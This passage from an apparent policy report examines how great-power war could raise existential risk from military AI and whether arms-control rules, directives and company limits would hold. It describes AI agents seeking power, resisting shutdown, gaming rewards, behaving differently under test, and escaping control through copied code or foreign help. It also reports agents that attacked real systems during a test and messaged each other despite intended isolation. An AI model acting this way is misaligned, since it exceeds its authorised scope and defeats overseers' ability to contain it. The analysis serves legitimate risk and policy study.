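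The danger is important even if this figure is low. If the average nuclear war killed a billion people, raising the probability of one by three percentage points would add 30 million expected deaths. The formula includes those deaths only if humanity never recovers.

### What an army would have to hand over

An AI agent could cause an existential catastrophe only if it pursued something its makers did not intend, it had enough skill and power to succeed against resistance, and people failed to stop it. The damage would also have to be worldwide and permanent.

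An army could give an AI agent much of the power it would need to cause an existential catastrophe. To run a military campaign, the agent would need secret intelligence, authority to command soldiers and machines, and permission to enter other countries' networks. To outlast its operators, it would also need computers they could not switch off, and electricity, repairs and spare parts that did not depend on their cooperation. Meeting these physical needs would be hard today because people do almost all of the work involved. It would be easier in a country that had automated its power stations and arms factories to win a long war.

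An army might lose the ability to supervise its agents well before then. Chin and colleagues list *requisite variety* among the conditions for control, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of one's goals. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action a minute, and an officer needs a minute to check an action. To check every action, the army needs 1,000 officers on duty at all times. With ten, it can check only 1% of the actions, even if regulations give those officers the power to stop any action.

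Rendall and colleagues give the usual reasons to expect trouble from a very capable agent. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Developers train agents with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable agents often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Testing may not catch the problem, because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

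How likely this is to end in catastrophe remains disputed. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such AI could fail to gain power. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

War would make commanders more reluctant to switch off a misbehaving agent. A commander who shuts it down during a battle gives up whatever advantage it provides, so under the earlier decision rule he would leave it running at any risk low enough to have justified deploying it.

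The agent might also get help from foreign governments. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, who imagined a superintelligence sending its code to governments with little to lose and promising them world domination. A government close to defeat would be more tempted by such an offer than one at peace.

However, another great power would also be trying to destroy the data centres, cables and power stations that the agent depends on, with far more force than any safety team would use. Armies also keep some of their networks separate from the internet, which makes it harder for an agent to spread, though it might still do so by persuading someone to carry a copy across.

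A perfectly obedient system could also lead to an existential catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny counts as one. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. A government that won a world war with loyal AI agents in command might need very few of them. This outcome requires a victor with worldwide reach, so a regional war is much less likely to lead to it.

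### The agent incidents of 2026

Some AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems while taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, and that agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. Kempkey and colleagues also list a separate 2026 incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

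The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that instructions and an intended barrier may not confine a capable agent. It also makes two worries about military agents less speculative. The agents might cooperate in ways their operators did not plan, and at first nobody might know who had released them.

The attack is much weaker evidence that an agent would try to seize power. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, which is a narrow aim. The test already involved breaking into computers, so the agents extended their task to the wrong target rather than inventing a new kind of behaviour. An agent that plans fuel deliveries might have less occasion to do anything similar. These agents also did not control weapons, command people or defeat a determined effort to shut them down.

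Nobody can work out a failure rate from such reports either, because they leave out the far larger number of runs in which nothing went wrong. But even a rare failure could matter in a war. For example, a military cyber agent that strayed from its list of targets might enter a network that an enemy also used for nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy, chips and the pace of AI

War would also affect AI systems that no army had yet deployed. Engineers could learn from the Hugging Face incident because the companies and outside investigators published what they found. In a great-power war, a government would probably classify a similar failure in a military agent. An enemy that learned of the failure through spies might treat it as a weakness to exploit rather than a warning about its own agents.

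American and Chinese researchers would find it hard to exchange safety results while their countries were fighting, and doing so might be a crime. The damage to cooperation could outlast the war, because governments that had just fought each other would have more reason to rush to build powerful AI and less reason to believe each other's promises to slow down.

But a war could also slow AI by destroying what it runs on. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so a war over the island could stop much of the supply. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips normally doubles every year, and a two-year war cuts new production by 80% (invented figures). Starting from 1, the stock would normally grow to 4. In the war it grows only to

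1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6

which it would otherwise have reached in about eight months. The war has delayed the growth in computing power by about 16 months.

Armed forces could still have more chips for AI in wartime than in peacetime, even though the total stock would be smaller. If they would have used 10% of the chips in peacetime, they would have had 0.4 out of 4 at the end of the two years. If the government took over half of the wartime stock of 1.6 for them, they would have 0.8. Companies would then have 0.8 for everything else, including research on better models and on how to make them safe, instead of 3.6.

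Attacks on data centres would reduce the stock itself. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war to stop the other's research while it looked harmless. But if they were already at war, a data centre would be one more target. In the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

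Whether a shortage of chips would make the world safer depends on which systems are dangerous. If an existential catastrophe requires agents far more capable than today's, a 16-month delay could mean they aren't built until after a short war has ended. If today's agents would be dangerous enough once they had military powers, the shortage would do little to reduce the risk, because the chips that run them already exist. The incidents of 2026 make the second possibility harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago, although hacking a company is still far from threatening humanity.

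### Is the danger the same in both kinds of war?

The formula in the first section assumes that a deployment is equally dangerous in a regional war and a great-power war. This is roughly true for drone swarms, which are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in either, but probably false for the other systems.

Great powers have more capable AI and more nuclear weapons, and they are also the countries best able to help when something goes wrong elsewhere. If an AI agent escaped from an army in a regional war, the United States and China could both be at peace and share an interest in tracing it, warning other countries and cutting off its access to data centres. If they were fighting each other, no country of comparable strength would be left to do this. A regional army would also probably use a model that anyone could download, so defenders elsewhere could already have studied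 it.

Kempkey and colleagues expect weak institutions and poor information in small wars, which would make those wars more dangerous. Regional wars are also more dangerous when the states involved have nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan each have more than the 100 bombs in Robock's calculation, so a false warning between them could be almost as disastrous for world food supplies as a limited nuclear exchange between great powers.

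The next table gives separate invented figures for each kind of system. The figure for nuclear systems in a great-power war is the 3 in 10,000 calculated above.

| System | Chance of deployment, regional war | Chance of catastrophe if deployed | Chance of deployment, great-power war | Chance of catastrophe if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | 10% | 0.001% | 80% | 0.001% |
| AI in nuclear command and warning | 2% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.03% |
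| General agents with military powers | 5% | 0.1% | 30% | 1% |

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a risk of about 0.5 in 10,000 for a regional war that cannot widen and about 32 in 10,000 for a great-power war. With a 5% chance of widening, the added risk is

0.05 × (0.0032 − 0.00005) = 0.00016

or 1.6 in 10,000. The first example in this report had 10 in 10,000 from the regional war itself and only 2 from the chance that it would widen. Now widening accounts for about three quarters of the total.

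General agents account for about 95% of the added risk, so the estimates for drones and nuclear systems hardly affect it. If an agent had the same 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a regional army as in a great power's, the regional war would carry a risk of 5 in 10,000, and its widening into a great-power war would add only 1.3 in 10,000.

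## Whether rules on military AI can hold during a war

The calculations so far assume that no law or agreement limits the chance of deployment. Several limits exist, but governments and companies set most of them in peacetime, and some include an exception for emergencies. These limits reduce the danger of a great-power war only if governments keep to them when afraid of losing.

### The right to reply in kind

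The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other countries joined with the reservation that they would obey it only towards other parties to the treaty, and only as long as the enemy and its allies obeyed it too. For these countries the ban was in effect a promise not to use these weapons first.

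The reservation probably made the ban sturdier, even though it looks like a loophole. A government that gave up gas completely would have had to trust its enemies in the war it most feared losing. With the reservation, it could obey the rule, keep a stockpile and still retaliate if attacked. Fear of retaliation was one reason the main European powers did not use gas against each other in 1939–45.

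The ban on gas gave much less protection to countries that had no gas of their own. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties when Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935, as were Iraq and Iran when Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dropped the right to reply in kind and relied on inspections instead. Syria joined it in 2013, and inspectors later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, which also could not reply in kind.

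### When a rule survives high stakes

Four things affect whether a government at war gains by breaking a rule. Let d be the rise in its chance of winning if it breaks the rule. The enemy detects the breach with probability v. If it does, it recognises the act as a breach and retaliates with probability c, which is higher when the rule draws a clear line. Retaliation lowers the violator's chance of winning by k. The government does better by keeping the rule if

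d < v × c × k

Suppose using gas would raise a country's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, retaliation would lower it by 20, and v and c are both 0.9 (all invented figures). The right-hand side is then 16.2 points, which is more than the 10-point gain, so the country should keep the rule. For a drone that secretly picks its own targets, v might be 0.3 and c 0.5. With the same gain and loss, the right-hand side is only 3 points, so the country gains by breaking the rule.

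This condition does not depend on the harm from defeat. If a leader has fifty times as much to lose, both sides of the condition are fifty times larger, so a rule enforced by retaliation can hold in a large war as well as a small one. A fixed penalty, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, does not grow with the stakes. On the scale used earlier, losing an island does 10 units of harm and losing a war for survival does 500. A 10-percentage-point gain in the chance of winning is therefore worth 1 unit in the small war and 50 in the large one. A penalty of 5 units would be enough to enforce the rule in the small war but not in the large one.

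If retaliation only cancels the advantage from breaking a rule (k = d), a country still gains on average by breaking it whenever it has some chance of getting away with it. Retaliation for using gas in Europe could have done more than cancel the advantage, because it could have hit cities as well as troops. Retaliation is also less of a deterrent to a country that is almost beaten. If using gas raises a country's chance of winning from 1% to 11%, retaliation can take away at most 11 points. Multiplying that by 0.9 twice gives an expected loss of 8.9 points, which is less than the 10 points gained.

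### The American directive and its waiver

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban the weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons also need a senior review in addition to the usual one. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need".

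A great-power war would be about as urgent a need as anyone can imagine, so the directive itself would allow the senior review to be waived. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. The waiver has some merit, because a government that could not relax the directive during a war might cancel all of it, including the parts that would have done some good. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing and human judgment would still formally apply.

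Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is, even in peacetime. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had been both autonomous and deadly enough to qualify or that every such weapon had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether they had approved any autonomous systems.

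Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons and the expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. A notice could therefore arrive after four weeks of strikes as heavy as those on Iran.

The directive is now under revision. In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, warning that a hurried revision could speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the waiver has become broader or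 narrower.

The US military quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI does so while people monitor it. It adds that faster wars and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

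The department is also building an organisation around these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The existing group for autonomous warfare started with $225 million in late 2025, and the department requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, about 240 times as much.

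Some critics of the directive think it covers too little and also want the military to move faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and missiles, although the software that assigns targets to them can also "select and engage" in the directive's sense. This is a good point, and extending the definition would bring AI used in command under a rule that now mostly doesn't cover it. The article's case against waiting is weaker, because it warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement, but also states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Its remedy is fairly cautious, since it proposes that the military experiment in training exercises before the next war.

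The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, may have its most lasting effect through equipment. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. If engineers build a reliable off switch in peacetime, it will still be there when a war starts, even if officials waive the rules. An approval requirement that exists only as a software setting is much easier to remove.

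### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties hold a review conference every five years. At the most recent conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

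Most governments wanted more. A UN General Assembly committee had voted in October to call for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

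But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what the others want. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. In a statement quoted by Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

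The objectors mainly argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. Anyone who orders an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. If a commander cannot meet these duties when using an autonomous weapon in a crowded city, using it there is already illegal. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. If so, a ban based on how a weapon works could rule out weapons that do less harm than the alternatives.

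If armies apply the existing law strictly, this is a reasonable case against a treaty meant only to protect civilians from inaccurate attacks. But armies may not apply it strictly during a war, because proportionality depends on a commander's judgment of what a target is worth, and that judgment changes with the commander's fear of defeat. Israel maintained that the looser limits it set after the Hamas attack were still lawful. The law of war also does little about the worst dangers in the previous section, because it regulates how armies attack. An AI agent that mistakes an exercise for an attack, or copies itself and can no longer be recalled, may not have broken any rule about civilians.

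A new protocol would probably not cover nuclear warning systems or cyber agents, because the convention deals with conventional weapons and the talks concern weapons that kill. Rules are most likely to hold where armies give up little by following them. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has largely held, and armies that follow it can still shoot enemy soldiers. An army under heavy jamming, however, may have no substitute for autonomous drones.

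### Promises between the United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement was easy because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The statement doesn't provide for inspections or penalties, and it doesn't define control. A president who had three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would still be complying with the statement. Russia, which inherited the semi-automatic Perimeter nuclear launch system from the Soviet Union, did not join it.

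On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel does not forbid anything, but it could keep an accident from becoming a war. At Anzio, a message from one commander to another was enough to explain a release of gas. If a Chinese autonomous vessel rammed an American ship, officials in Beijing could tell Washington within the hour that the vessel had malfunctioned.

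China has tended to close such channels when relations get worse. It suspended several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel also helps only if each side believes what the other tells it. The Americans would have reason to doubt a claim that an attack was a malfunction, because an army that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to say the same thing.

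### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also set limits on how armies use their models. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and three other American AI companies each signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's reason for excluding such weapons, which was that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. That objection to autonomous weapons could disappear as the models improve.

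After negotiations failed, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". He formally designated it as one four days later under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Department of War argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI and that nothing justified treating it as a security risk.

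The courts have so far split. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges held that the risk need not involve malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed military version of Claude. The judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

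Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, calling the Pentagon's process a sham and warning that it would discourage companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court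 had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The department has most reason to worry about a model that refuses without warning during a battle. It has less reason to worry about a limit written into a contract, because planners who know in advance that they can't use a model for autonomous weapons can choose another one. But the disagreement over a potential operation suggests that the two sides might read the same contract differently when there is no time to argue about it.

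Company limits are unlikely to restrain an army at war for long, whoever wins in court. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Even if each of the eight independently had a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 1 in 256. A refusal matters more when one company's model is well ahead, and the former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cyber capabilities.

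The June memo also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets this to mean that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model even for safety reasons. The clause makes military sense because an enemy could bribe or hack a company that was able to shut the system down. But if the people who understand a model best discovered a dangerous fault during a war, they could not stop the model themselves.

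### How the current rules compare

The table rates each limit on the four conditions, with the Geneva Protocol for comparison. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Limit | Visible breaches | Retaliation likely | Little military value lost | Clear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Mostly | Yes, if the enemy has gas | Mostly | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Hardly, except waivers to Congress | No | No, under heavy jamming | No |
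| Existing law of war | Deaths, but not who chose the target | Sometimes | Partly | No |
| Instrument due in 2028 | Rarely | Unlikely | No for drones | Undecided |
| Biden–Xi statement | No | No | Yes | For launch, not for warning |
| US–China incident channel | Yes, if nobody answers | No | Yes | Partly |
| Company limits | To the company, at most | No | No for drones | Partly |

The ratings for visibility, clarity and retaliation should be multiplied rather than added, because the threat of retaliation won't deter a breach that nobody can see, however clear the limit is. The Biden–Xi statement is the current limit most likely to survive a war, mainly because leaders want to decide for themselves whether to launch nuclear weapons, at least while they can communicate with their forces.

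None of these limits directly addresses general agents that have military powers, the largest source of added risk in the previous section's example. The June memo's requirement that systems be controllable applies to agents in principle, but American officials would judge whether their own systems complied.

A narrower rule might do better than any in the table. For example, the United States and China could agree not to send AI agents into each other's nuclear command networks. Either country could find a breach by searching its own computers, though perhaps not in time, and could reply in kind. A government that did not want a nuclear war would lose little by obeying. But it would be hard to define which networks the rule covers, because some carry orders for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and attacking the conventional missiles has real military value. To make the rule clear,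 each country would have to separate its networks or tell the other which ones to leave alone, and an enemy could use that information to choose targets.
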